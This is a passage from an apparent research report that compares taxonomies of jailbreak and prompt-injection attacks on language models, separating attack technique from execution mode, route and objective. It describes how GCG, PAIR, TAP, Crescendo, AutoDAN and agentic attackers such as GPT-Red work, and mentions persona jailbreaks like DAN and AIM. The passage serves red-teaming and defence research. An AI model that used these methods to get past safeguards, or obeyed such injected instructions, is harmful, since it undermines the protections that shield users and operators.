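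Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), by Mehrotra and colleagues, adds selection to this process. In each round, the attacking model writes several variations of every prompt it has kept. Before the target sees them, a second model, the evaluator, discards those unlikely to work. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers, and only the best prompts go on to the next round. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) restates this as beam search, a standard method that searches a tree and keeps a fixed number of branches at each level. It describes the first discarding step as removing prompts that have drifted from the original goal. PAIR corresponds to a single path through such a tree.

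Mehrotra and colleagues tested how much branching and pruning each contribute to TAP. Without branching, so that each prompt had only one variation, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method, but the attack needed almost twice as many queries.

In reinforcement learning, the loop changes the attacker as well as the attack. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a typical round. The attacking model writes several attacks for each goal in a set, the target answers them, and a scorer rates the answers. The system then removes near-duplicates, adjusts the attacking model's weights, and loads the new version for the next round. Training compares attacks on the same goal. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red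 Teaming* (2026), the attacking model writes 16 attacks for one request. If some succeed and others fail, training shifts the model toward attacks like the successful ones and away from attacks like the failures.

Such training can leave the technique open or fix it. The attacking model in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* gets no descriptions or examples of strategies, so it has to find one itself. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), part of the reward depends on how well a prompt follows its strategy. The reward is also multiplied by a score for staying on the original objective, so a fluent prompt that follows the strategy but asks for something else gets almost no reward.

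### What the search needs

The access an optimized attack needs depends on how it scores candidate prompts. Nasr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of black-box access, one where the attacker sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens and one where the attacker sees only the text the model produces. GCG needs the weights because it calculates gradients. AutoDAN needs the probability of a chosen phrase. PAIR and TAP need only the replies, so they can run directly against commercial systems.

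Query counts can mislead when the methods differ this much. GCG's budget of 256,000 queries is about 2,800 times PAIR's limit of 90. But a GCG query only calculates the probability of a short, known phrase, while a PAIR query makes the target write an answer and also uses an attacking model and a judge. The attacker can run GCG's queries on their own computer, where no provider can see them. PAIR is still far cheaper in practice. Chao and colleagues report that finding a successful attack on the open model Vicuna took PAIR 34 seconds on average and cost less than three cents.

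### Attackers that plan

In PAIR, a model writes prompts but cannot change the procedure it runs in. An agentic attacker can decide when to run a test, which technique to try, whether to write a program, and when to stop.

GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker for testing its own models, can revise a draft attack as often as its budget allows before it submits a final version. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) give it a goal, such as getting an agent to leak private data, and two tools. One is a terminal, where it can store drafts and write programs that combine or vary them. The other sends a draft to the target model and returns what the target did, along with feedback from judges and often the target's token probabilities. In one case, GPT-Red wrote a fake search result that imitated the target's own reasoning, and the target treated the planted instructions as its own thoughts.

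However, the researchers usually choose where GPT-Red's attack goes, typically a single tool response or an unimportant file, and automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. So an attacker can work agentically without controlling everything. GPT-Red also learned its skills through an optimization loop, using reinforcement learning against models that were training to resist it. It now works agentically on each new goal.

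Other systems rely on a store of known techniques. *Stop Fixating on Prompts* (2026) describes AutoRedTeamer, from 2025, as using two agents. One finds new attacks in the research literature and implements them, while the other selects and combines attacks using a memory of earlier results. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) gives its attacker a library of strategies as a long-term memory. This attacker can see the target agent's output at every step during training, but has only black-box access during testing.

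Some systems are borderline cases between agentic and optimized attacks. The planner in *DREAM* (2025) retrieves suitable attacks from a library, picks one with a scoring formula, runs it, and updates its record of the target. After repeated failures, it returns to an earlier decision and tries another path. Like an agentic attacker, it plans over many steps and chooses among techniques, but it chooses by a fixed formula. The reinforcement-learning attacker that gets no strategy descriptions is also a borderline case. It picks its own technique, but "optimized" fits it better because it has no tools and doesn't control how the search runs.

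The agentic mode still involves people. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an agent that organizes the testing while a human operator sets its direction. Although a person chooses the goal, the attack is agentic because the agent works out how to pursue it.

### Crescendo, by hand and by machine

Crescendo, an attack introduced by Russinovich and colleagues, shows how one technique can move between modes. The attacker starts with a harmless question related to the forbidden subject and asks for a little more each time, referring to what the model has just written. No single message needs to look harmful. Russinovich and colleagues compare this to the foot-in-the-door tactic in psychology, where agreeing to a small request makes someone more likely to agree to a larger one. They think the attack works because models tend to follow patterns and give weight to recent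 text, especially text they generated.

They first ran it by hand on ten tasks and seven systems. It worked in 69 of the 70 combinations, although a filter caught the output in two of these. They then built Crescendomation, a tool in which a language model writes the questions and refines them using feedback on refusals and the quality of the answers. The technique stayed the same, and so did the interaction shape, since each message still depended on the last reply. Only the execution mode changed, from manual to optimized. Crescendomation isn't agentic, because its designers had already chosen the technique and the procedure.

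Later researchers have used the name "Crescendo" for attackers with quite different resources. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) used both manual and automated versions, and allowed the automated one ten turns and ten backtracks (withdrawing a refused question and trying another). *PsychoPass* (2026) used the same software with eight turns and two backtracks, and counted an attack as successful once a judge's score reached 0.8 out of 1. Two results for "Crescendo" may therefore differ solely because of the limits on turns and backtracks.

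*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) ran Crescendo largely from a script. Four escalating messages came from a prepared bank, and the fifth asked a multiple-choice question. The program could replace up to two messages depending on whether the model complied or refused. These replacements make the attack slightly responsive to the target, so it isn't "scripted" on a strict reading of the definition, which requires a fixed series of messages. "Scripted, with up to two branches" would be a more informative entry than either label alone.

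*MT-JailBench* (2026) avoids some of this trouble by dividing each multi-turn attack into five parts: the strategy, prompt generation, prompt refinement, evaluation, and the rule that controls what happens next. Researchers can then say that two versions of Crescendo share a strategy but use different judges or control rules. Only the strategy belongs to technique, and the other four parts specify how someone carries it out.

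### Discovery and use

The classification becomes harder when one person or program finds an attack and another sends it. Zou and colleagues found suffixes by running GCG on open models and then used them on the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. The search was optimized, needed a model's weights and took many thousands of calculations, but someone who copies such a suffix from a paper into a chatbot needs only an account and a minute. "Manual" is the nearest label for what this person does, since they decide what to send and whether to try again, although they wrote none of the suffix.

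Howard and Longstaff had a similar problem because the tools in their scheme can contain one another. A toolkit contains scripts, and someone has to type a command to start a script. They classified each attack by the most sophisticated tool involved. Under that rule, the pasted suffix would count as optimized. The rule gives every attack a single label, but here it would hide how little the sender needed to know or own.

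It is better to record the mode twice, once for the discovery of an attack and once for its use. Discovery is all the work of finding an input that succeeds, and use is sending that input to the system the attacker wants to affect. An attack discovered by hand can be used automatically, and the reverse is also possible. In the study by Bazinska and colleagues, for example, players discovered the attacks by hand, and a program then used them on 34 models.

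Sometimes discovery and use can't be separated. A person running Crescendo on a live chatbot finds the attack while carrying it out. The same is true of a PAIR run against a commercial system, where the last prompt is the one that works. Russinovich and colleagues point out that it is also hard to build a fixed test set of Crescendo conversations because they depend on the model's replies. Unlike a saved suffix, which can be resent unchanged, a saved Crescendo conversation may stop making sense once a new target answers differently.

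Agents that write optimizers add another stage. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that improve on GCG by writing new search algorithms. In each round, an agent reads the results so far, programs a new variant and tests it. The agent never writes an attack itself. The paper contrasts this with PAIR and TAP, where the language model produces the harmful prompts directly. Most of the agents' progress came from recombining parts of existing methods and adjusting their settings. The agents did much worse when they started with GCG alone instead of a library of more than 30 methods.

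A suffix found this way is discovered in two stages, an agentic one that produces the algorithm and an optimized one in which the algorithm produces the suffix. The agents didn't need the eventual target for the first stage. They developed some of their algorithms by forcing unrelated models to output random tokens, and the researchers then used these algorithms for prompt injection against a model trained to resist it. The team has published the algorithms, so anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can now run them without an agent, and calling that person's attack agentic would overstate what they need.

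Agents can take over other stages of discovery too. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent edits a program that generates jailbreaks, and keeps or undoes each edit depending on the resulting score. The agent in *AgenticRed* (2026) designs attack systems out of simpler agents that write, critique and improve prompts. Anyone who calls an attack "agentic" should therefore specify what the agent made: the attack text, a program that writes such text, or a search algorithm.

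The cases look like this when discovery and use have separate entries:

| Attack | Discovery | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix pasted into a public chatbot | Optimized, with the weights of open models | Manual, with an ordinary account |
| Game attack from Bazinska and colleagues | Manual, with a score after each attempt | Scripted, on 34 models |
| Crescendo typed into a chatbot | Manual | Manual, in the same conversation |
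| GPT-Red's final injection | Agentic, with trial queries | Scripted: a program inserts the text once |
| Suffix from an algorithm in *Claudini* | Agentic for the algorithm, then optimized for the suffix | Scripted, in the researchers' tests |

When a study gives only one mode, it is usually the mode of discovery, because papers tend to describe how their authors produced an attack. The mode of use still matters to whoever runs the target. GPT-Red may make many trial queries, but Wallace and colleagues discard them all before inserting the final attack. If an attacker did the same on a private copy of a model, the company running the real system would see one altered document and no trace of the search.

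## How published taxonomies mix or separate the two

A simple way to test a taxonomy of attacks is to check whether its top-level categories all describe the same property. "Role-play" describes what the text does to the model, "manual" describes who produced the attempts, and "multi-turn" describes the length of the conversation. An attack should fit only one category on a level if they all describe the same property. But in a taxonomy that puts these three on one level, a role-play that a person types over five messages fits all of them, and whoever sorts it needs another rule to choose.

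A taxonomy that mixes technique and delivery can still help a team collect a varied sample of attacks, but it is less suited to finding out why some attacks succeed.

### What each taxonomy is for

*JailMeter* used its five types as a checklist for covering the range of jailbreak attacks in a test set. The test set was for programs that judge whether a jailbreak has worked. The team reproduced 11 attack methods on 60 harmful questions, which gave 660 prompts. They preferred a coarse list because some known attacks, such as changing the settings that control how a model picks its words, have no prompt to send.

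*JailMeter* took its list of five jailbreak types from *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails* (2025) by Xunguang Wang, Zhenlan Ji and colleagues, which compares guardrails, the filters around a model. ("SoK" means "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey.) The survey first divides jailbreaks into single-turn and multi-turn. It then divides only the single-turn ones into manual, optimization-based, generation-based and implicit, because there was little multi-turn research to divide. *JailMeter* put multi-turn and the four single-turn types in one flat list. *STShield* (2025), which proposes a jailbreak detector, has a similar flat list: manual, optimization-based, generation-based, indirect and multilingual.

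Two other jailbreak taxonomies support comparisons between attacks. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 methods on the same eight models with the same 160 forbidden questions, because earlier papers had used conditions too different to compare. The 2026 *SoK* on jailbreak robustness tabulates 34 attacks and argues that success rates alone are a poor basis for comparing them.

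Three recent surveys cover attacks on AI agents. *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows 116 attacks through an agent's planning, memory and tools. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 37 papers on prompt injection and compares the attacks with the ones defenders use in tests. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) matches 284 attacks with the safeguards proposed against them.

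The last two taxonomies are meant to separate technique from the way an attack is generated. *Guarding the Guardrails*, from Sapienza University of Rome, provides labels for conversations so that a detector can learn to recognize the technique used. Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks built theirs to check whether public benchmarks cover the known attacks.

The table applies the test to all of these and to the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues.

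| Taxonomy | Top-level categories | Question they answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JailMeter* | Manual, optimization-based, generation-based; implicit; multi-turn | Execution mode; technique; interaction shape | Mixed |
| Guardrail *SoK* | Single-turn, multi-turn | Interaction shape | Consistent at the top, mixed below |
| *STShield* | Manual, optimization-based, generation-based; indirect, multilingual | Execution mode; technique | Mixed |
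| Chu and colleagues | Human-, heuristic-, feedback- and fine-tuning-based; obfuscation-based; parameter-based | Execution mode; technique; model settings | Mixed |
| Robustness *SoK* | LLM-, template- and logprob-based; shuffle-, flaw- and strategy-based; multi-round | Execution mode; technique; interaction shape | Mixed |
| Mia and colleagues | Black-box, white-box | Access | Consistent at the top, then a different question on each branch |
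| Wang and colleagues | Heuristic, optimization | Execution mode | Consistent at the top, mixed below |
| Vassilev and colleagues (direct attacks) | Optimization-based, manual, automated red teaming | Execution mode | Consistent, but under the heading "Attack Techniques" |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Eight classes, from prompt injection to planning manipulation | Mostly which part of the agent the attack works through | Route and objective separate; no execution mode |
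| *Guarding the Guardrails* | Seven families, such as persuasion and obfuscation | Technique | Separate, with a slip in the results |
| Iyer and colleagues | Grid of four targets and six techniques; generation methods apart | Objective; technique, plus one route | Separate, with a route among the techniques |

### The same attack under different headings

GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR show what the mixing does in practice.

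| Taxonomy | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail *SoK* | Optimization-based | Optimization-based | Generation-based |
| Chu and colleagues | Feedback-based | Heuristic-based | Feedback-based |
| Robustness *SoK* | Logprob-based | Logprob-based | LLM-based |
| Mia and colleagues | White-box, gradient-based | White-box, search-based | Black-box, user-agent interaction |
| Iyer and colleagues (grid) | Obfuscation | Obfuscation | Persuasion |

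GCG and PAIR share a category only in the taxonomy by Chu and colleagues, who group them because both change the prompt in response to feedback. GCG and AutoDAN share a category in three of the five rows, although GCG produces unreadable suffixes and AutoDAN produces readable role-play prompts.

All of these placements are accurate, since GCG optimizes, uses feedback and needs gradients. But a reader who combined one paper's results for "optimization-based" attacks with another's for "feedback-based" attacks would be combining results for different sets of attacks. The reader also learns almost nothing from the first four rows about the text that reaches the target, which is the target's only input.

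### Categories that hide a second variable

When a category groups attacks by how they were made, its results also depend on which techniques it contains. *JailMeter* includes two attacks that fill the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. It classifies ICA as generation-based, but I-FSJ as optimization-based because I-FSJ searches at random through a pool of examples for a combination that works. Under this report's definitions, the two attacks share a technique, demonstration by example, and differ in execution mode.

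I-FSJ is also the only optimization-based attack among the 11, so the test set counts as covering optimization even though it contains no unreadable suffixes like those GCG produces. This matters for *JailMeter*'s purpose because a judge program reads the original question and the target's response, and the form of the response depends on what the prompt asked for, such as a story or a piece of code. Who or what wrote the prompt makes no difference to the judge, so a checklist of techniques would have ensured variety better.

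In the study by Chu and colleagues, the "human-based" category consists of the three prompts with the most votes on one public website. One of them, AIM, casts the model as a character who is "always intelligent and Machiavellian", and the names of the other two suggest a pretend developer mode. The category's success rate therefore measures only how often these three prompts work. A person could also translate a request into Zulu, but the study counts that as obfuscation.

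Chu and colleagues' "fine-tuning-based" category includes MasterKey, in which the attacker trains a model on successful jailbreaks and has it rewrite other prompts. The MasterKey code was not available, so they rewrote the AIM jailbreak prompt using the best template from the MasterKey paper. The category label therefore describes how MasterKey's inventors discovered the attack, although the test used a fixed template.

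Chu and colleagues also report that heuristic-based attacks, which include AutoDAN, usually work well and transfer between models, but even lightweight defense models stop them completely. They attribute this to the methods starting from hand-written jailbreak prompts, which gives the resulting prompts similar patterns. If that is right, the defenses detect the inherited text, and a similar search from an unfamiliar starting text might get through. The study's summary table lists separately whether each method needs such a starting prompt, and this requirement explains the result better than the category does.

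The robustness *SoK* defines each of its seven classes by a "distinct underlying mechanism" and assigns borderline attacks by their dominant mechanism, much as the MLCommons benchmark does. That rule is hard to apply to PAIR and to PAP, an attack in which a language model rephrases requests using known persuasion techniques. The survey puts PAP under strategy-based attacks and PAIR under LLM-based attacks. But one version of PAIR's instructions has the attacking model appeal to an authority, so both attacks could produce a request that cites an invented expert. Iyer and colleagues put both in their persuasion column.

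The survey then observes that logprob-based, strategy-based and LLM-based attacks dominate the field, and they make up about two thirds of the 34 attacks it lists. This does not show which techniques researchers study most, because only "strategy-based" describes a technique and the persuasive prompts that PAIR generates count toward a different class. The same table has separate columns for the attacker's access, the need for feedback, and whether the prompts come mainly from human rules or from an algorithm, so a reader could build a two-axis version from it with little extra reading.

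The guardrail *SoK* classifies defenses on separate axes but puts attacks in a list that mixes technique with delivery. It describes every guardrail on six dimensions, such as when it acts, how it works, and whether it examines single tokens, whole messages or whole conversations. The list of attacks is first divided into single-turn and multi-turn, which suits a paper about guardrails, because a guardrail that examines one message at a time may miss an attack spread over several. But the multi-turn category includes human testers, Crescendo, and a system in which several agents plan and refine the attack, which have little in common apart from the number of messages.

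### Trees that change the question

A taxonomy can also mix technique and delivery below its top level. Mia and colleagues first separate black-box from white-box attacks. They sort the black-box attacks by where each attack acts on an agent: the user's input, the agent's planning and reasoning, its tools, its memory, or its messages to other agents. They sort the white-box attacks by whether the attacker optimizes them using gradients, a search, or the model's internal representations.

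This tree is reasonable for readers who want to know which part of an agent is exposed, but it doesn't allow comparisons across its two branches. It places PAIR and TAP, which run search loops, beside ArtPrompt, which draws sensitive words as ASCII art. It lists an optimizer for GCG but no surface, although an attacker could put GCG's suffix in a user's message or a web page. It also classifies GCG as white-box even when someone copies a finished suffix into a public chatbot.

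Mia and colleagues recorded much of the missing information elsewhere, by coding each study for access, attack surface, persistence, interaction structure, optimization mechanism and other properties. They also distinguish how an attack enters from its objective. In the web page example from the start of this report, the entry point is retrieved content and the objective is data theft. But the example might fall outside their survey, because they count a prompt injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy.

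Wang and colleagues first divide attacks by how the attacker generates the payload. In their count, 23 of the 37 papers use heuristic methods and 14 use optimization. This division fits their argument that defenders mostly test against heuristic templates and so learn little about attacks found by search. They divide the optimization branch by the same criterion, into gradient-based attacks (6 papers) and genetic or sampling-based ones (8).

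The heuristic branch mixes two kinds of category. Its subtypes are manual templates (16 papers), generation by a language model without repeated search (3), and structural encoding (4). The first two describe who or what writes the payload, while structural encoding describes a disguise, such as Base64 or an unusual file layout, which a person or a program could produce.

The survey's table has a separate column for how each attack is hidden, which lists three papers as "encoding". Two of them are under manual templates and only one is under structural encoding. A reader who looked for encoded injections in the structural encoding category would miss two of the three.

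The tree also has no category for an encoded injection found by search, just as the NIST taxonomy has none for a machine-written role-play.

### A separate dimension that joins the ranking

*Guarding the Guardrails* names its seven families for what the prompt does: impersonation and fiction, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, obfuscation, conflicting goals, and data poisoning. To try the scheme on real attempts, the researchers had 48 master's students attack Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English, in two-hour sessions. The students had nine tasks, such as getting the model to reveal a hidden word. The researchers labeled all 1,364 resulting conversations by hand, usually with more than one technique, and 185 of the attacks succeeded.

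The students had no time to run search programs, but they could try trigger strings that earlier researchers had found by optimization. When an attack relied mainly on such a string, the annotators gave it the label "Automatic Attacks" instead of one of the seven families. The paper describes this category as an orthogonal dimension, then lists it in the same table as the families, where it has the highest success rate:

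| Category | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic Attacks | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| Data poisoning | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
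| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

The numbers in this table are too small to show that automation works better than every human technique. The 95% confidence intervals for Automatic Attacks (about 14% to 37%) and data poisoning (about 13% to 23%) overlap. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time. Even this overstates the evidence, because only 48 people produced all the conversations. The tasks also differed a great deal, so the result for any category depends partly on which tasks people used it for. For example, students succeeded in 48% of their attempts to get around one arbitrary restriction.

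The label is misleading as well, because it describes the discovery of the strings. The students used them by hand.

These strings already fit a category in the taxonomy's obfuscation family, "Lexical Techniques", which covers short phrases or tokens that reliably trigger unsafe behavior, whether a person or an optimizer found them. Moving all 51 conversations into that family would raise its success rate from 9.4% to 13.2% and its rank from last of the seven families to about fourth, assuming none of the 51 already has a label from that family. The paper also counts 41 conversations that used Lexical Techniques alone, 12 of them successful, so it is hard to tell how well the annotators separated the two labels.

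Delivery also appears in the families in two other places. "Incremental Poisoning" partly describes interaction shape, since it spreads a request over several messages, and "Embedded Prompting" partly describes route, since it includes instructions hidden in uploaded files. The entry on rewording separates technique from delivery better. It defines the technique by what happens to the text and adds that a program can automate the search for new wordings.

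These slips do little harm to the taxonomy's main purpose of describing what a detector should look for. The researchers gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreaks and asked whether the user was attempting one. It recognized 65.9% of them without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. All 91 were attacks, so the test can't show whether the taxonomy also made GPT-5 more likely to flag innocent conversations. GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques, finding on average 22% of the correct families without the taxonomy and 26% with it.

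### A tree for methods and a grid for attacks

Iyer and colleagues separate the two questions more thoroughly by using two schemes. The first is their tree of 507 categories, of which 430 are types of attack and 77 are ways of discovering attacks, grouped under "Attack Generation". The second is the grid of targets and techniques.

Generation methods account for 2,465 of the 6,123 mentions in the tree, or about 40%. They also seem to make mentions harder to sort. Sixty of the lowest-level categories each contain ten or more distinct attacks, and four of the six that Iyer and colleagues most want to split are generation methods, such as repeated revision by a language model. AutoDAN and GCG each go by many names, and AutoDAN has 11 in 259 papers. Merging such variants reduced 6,366 mentions to 2,521 distinct attacks.

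GCG shows how the two schemes work together. In the tree, it is a gradient-based method under Attack Generation. The team places it in the grid based only on the suffix it produces. The attacker wants forbidden content, so the row is "Safety & Alignment Bypass". The team judges that the suffix gets past input filters, so the column is "Obfuscation". To avoid double counting, the team tracks "GCG" (the method) and "adversarial suffix" (its product) as separate entries.

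The principle is sound, but placing GCG under obfuscation is doubtful. Iyer and colleagues define each column by the defense that would defeat its attacks. For obfuscation, that defense is a model that perfectly decodes every representation, which would not help against GCG because the harmful request is already in plain words.

AutoDAN is more clearly misclassified. In their audit of benchmarks, Iyer and colleagues group it with GCG among methods that produce "adversarial tokens or suffixes", again under obfuscation. But AutoDAN produces readable role-play prompts, and their own tree lists role-play under deception and psychological manipulation. Their rule classifies attacks by output, so AutoDAN belongs under persuasion. The two methods seem to share a column because both search automatically, which is the property the grid was supposed to leave out.

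A deeper problem is that many methods can produce more than one kind of attack. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that GCG might generate an obfuscation attack, a jailbreak or a prompt injection. Yet the grid puts each of the 77 methods in one cell and counts them all in its total of 507. The grid would be more accurate if it left out the methods and included only the attacks they have produced.

### A route among the techniques

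The grid's six technique columns are instructional, persuasion, obfuscation, cross-modal, indirect injection and model internals. Indirect injection is a delivery route, so that column doesn't specify what the text does once the model reads it.

The column suits the team's purpose, because each column stands for a layer of defense, and this one stands for the boundary between trusted instructions and outside data. The drawback shows in the empty cells. No category in the tree combines indirect injection with safety bypass, and none of the benchmarks tests that combination. Iyer and colleagues explain that such an attack is "inherently compound", because the injected text must also contain persuasion or obfuscation to overcome the model's safety training.

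The role-play request placed in a web page, described at the start of this report, is an attack of this kind. It falls under two columns of the grid only because one of those columns is a route. With route as a separate axis, the attack has one technique (role-play), one route (indirect) and one objective (forbidden content). A benchmark designer would see this combination as an ordinary gap to fill.

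The hidden line that forwards a user's emails raises another problem because it could be classified in two ways. The attacker wants data, which points to the row for information exfiltration. But Iyer and colleagues also place an attack under "System & Tool Hijacking" if it succeeds when the model carries out an action, and forwarding emails is an action. This may explain why the grid has no categories where information exfiltration meets indirect injection, and why the paper describes that cell as absent from the literature. Yet two of the benchmarks in its audit test that cell, one of them with 544 cases.

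### What the benchmarks cover

The grid is mainly useful for checking which kinds of attack a benchmark covers. HarmBench, which has 18 attack methods and 510 harmful behaviors, covers four cells in the safety bypass row, two of them only partly. InjecAgent (1,054 cases) and AgentDojo (629 cases) test agents against indirect injection, and both cover the same two cells. Together the three benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 4 if partly covered cells are excluded. Three further benchmarks add no new cells.

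The problems with the columns have little effect on the low total. If we count only the 19 cells that contain at least one category of attack, the benchmarks cover five of them, which raises coverage from 25% to 26%. The benchmarks also cover nothing in the row for service disruption, where the attacker tries to slow a system down or run up its costs, and this would be true however the columns were defined. One published attack in this row makes reasoning models generate up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly. The benchmarks would miss it because they check only what the answer contains.

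Counting categories instead of cells changes the result more. The covered cells contain about 80% of the tree's categories, because researchers have concentrated on the same attacks as benchmark designers. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because a neglected type of attack isn't necessarily harmless. That is a fair reason, but counting cells gives a cell with one category the same weight as a cell with 125.

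The grid also has no axis for execution mode, so the audit can't show which kinds of attacker the benchmarks simulate. JailbreakBench covers persuasion with PAIR, which revises its prompts in response to the target, while StrongREJECT uses persona prompts, but the audit counts both in the same cell. A company could test its model against every technique in the grid using only stored prompts, and the audit would score this as full coverage even though the company never tested against an attacker who adapts.

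### How far people agree

Clearer axes should make attacks easier to sort consistently. In the study by Iyer and colleagues, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.84 when choosing a cell, compared with 0.70 on the full list of 507. Most of the disagreements on the full list were about how specific the label should be. In 29 of 34 cases, one annotator accepted the existing label and the other wanted a more specific one nearby.

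In 16 of the 34 disagreements, the annotators put the attack in different cells. In nine of these 16, they agreed on the target but differed on the technique. When the two language models disagreed about technique, they most often differed on whether an attack was persuasion or obfuscation. Iyer and colleagues also mention, as a limitation, that some categories contain attacks that share a delivery mechanism but differ in technique. Even when the axes are separated, each one still needs good definitions.

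Truong-Le and colleagues give each attack one class according to its cause and record the delivery channel, point of entry, objective and several other properties separately. A malicious instruction counts as the same attack whether it arrives by web page, email or tool output, as long as it exploits the same confusion between instructions and data. Memory poisoning gets its own class only when the stored memory is essential to the attack and not just a way to deliver an instruction. The scheme doesn't record execution mode, so it can't distinguish a tool description that a person wrote from one that a search program tuned.

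Two people coded the sources independently. They agreed fairly well on how to classify attacks, but much less on what counted as one attack. They chose the same class for 78.6% of the 159 attacks they could compare, with a kappa of 0.75. However, only 164 of the 367 attacks they identified between them appeared on both lists.

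## Are technique and delivery independent?

An attack's technique clearly doesn't determine its route, because a web page can carry any text that a user can type. It's less clear that technique is independent of execution mode, because people, scripts and search programs tend to produce different kinds of text.

### Three meanings of "independent"

Technique and mode are *logically* independent if every combination of the two is possible. They are *statistically* independent if knowing an attack's technique doesn't help anyone predict its mode. In symbols,

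*P*(mode | technique) = *P*(mode),

so if 30% of all attacks are manual, then 30% of role-plays are manual, and so are 30% of encoded requests.

Technique and delivery are independent *in effect* if changing the delivery changes the success rate equally for every technique. Suppose a search program raises the success rate of role-play from 20% to 40% and that of encoding from 10% to 30%. The effects look independent in percentage points, because both rates rise by 20, but dependent in ratios, because role-play's rate doubles while encoding's triples. Anyone who claims independence in effect therefore has to say which scale they are using.

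A useful taxonomy needs dimensions that are logically independent, or close to it, because otherwise many of its combinations would be meaningless. The dimensions can still be statistically related. Doctors record both a patient's age and diagnosis, although the two are related, because age doesn't fully determine the diagnosis.

Technique and delivery can be classified separately even if their effects on an attack's success aren't independent. If a search program helps role-play much more than it helps encoding, a reader learns little from a success rate for role-play without knowing the delivery mode, which is a reason to record both. The documentation of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, describes success as depending on how strategy, goal and target interact, and recommends running several strategies because none is best everywhere. It also marks separately whether each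 strategy follows a fixed script or uses an attacking model.

### Keeping the technique and changing the mode

One can test whether technique and delivery are logically independent by holding a technique fixed and looking for a published attack in each delivery mode. Some of the examples below come from PyRIT, a toolkit Microsoft uses to test AI systems by attacking them, and from Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies*, which lists the attacks available in a similar tool. Two others come from research papers. *h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a programming language for jailbreaks, and *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used one AI agent to look for weaknesses in others. The table sorts attacks by how someone produced the text, so if an attack was discovered in one mode and used in another, the table gives the mode of discovery.

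| Technique | Manual | Scripted | Optimized | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | The DAN and AIM personas | PyRIT's role-play attack | AutoDAN | No clear example |
| Persuasion | Students' attempts on Minerva-7B | PAP | PAIR, with appeals to authority | Ownership claim described by Mao and colleagues |
| Encoding | Students' attempts on Minerva-7B | Base64 and Morse code in Promptfoo | Programs found by the search in h4rm3l | No clear example |
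| Demonstration by example | Hand-written examples | PyRIT's many-shot attack | I-FSJ | No clear example |
| Planted instruction | Injections typed by players of a game | Five fixed phrasings in AgentDojo | Injections found by genetic search | GPT-Red's fake search result |
| Unreadable suffix | Impractical | Impractical | GCG | Suffixes from the algorithms in *Claudini* |

Nineteen of the 24 cells have an example. PyRIT's role-play attack counts as scripted even though a language model writes the prompt. As Microsoft describes it, the model turns the objective into a movie script or similar fiction and sends it once, without using feedback.

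Three agentic cells are empty, but agentic attackers could probably use those techniques too. GPT-Red can write programs, and encoding a text takes one line of code. Promptfoo offers an agent that chooses which types of attack to try based on its earlier attempts, and nothing prevents it from choosing role-play. The examples may be missing because papers on agentic attackers tend to describe the agent and its success rate in more detail than the texts it wrote.

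The two cells marked "impractical" are different because the definition of a meaningless suffix does not exclude them. A person could write such a suffix but has no way to find one that works. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, there are more than 10<sup>80</sup> possible 20-token suffixes, and nobody can tell by looking which will work. A script that ignores feedback can try suffixes faster than a person but is no better at choosing them. Both cells would be filled if the table recorded how attacks are used instead of how they are discovered.

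*Claudini* fits its cell only loosely, because its agents wrote search algorithms rather than suffixes. If the table had a seventh row for Crescendo's gradual escalation, the scripted cell would be hard to fill, because each message depends on the model's previous reply.

Gradient search requires a model's weights, but an attacker without the target's weights can search on an open model, as Zou and colleagues did, or use one of the gradient-free methods that *Claudini* lists. Access therefore limits which types of search an attacker can run on the target itself. Since access and type of search both describe how someone produces an attack, this limit doesn't link technique to delivery.

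One example per cell shows that a combination exists but not how common it is. Technique and mode appear to be statistically dependent among the methods in the HarmBench benchmark, as Iyer and colleagues sort them. They put all the gradient and evolutionary methods that produce text under obfuscation, so you can guess a method's technique if you know it uses gradients. Guessing the mode from the technique is harder, because the persuasion group contains three modes: prompts that people wrote, PAP's one-pass rewrites, and the search loops of PAIR and TAP. Part of the pattern also comes from a sorting error, since AutoDAN doesn't belong under obfuscation.

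### How one column can create a dependence

Measuring the dependence properly would take a large collection of attacks sorted by both technique and mode. The grid by Iyer and colleagues has no axis for mode, but it crosses technique with the attacker's target, and it is a good example of how such a measurement can mislead. These are its counts:

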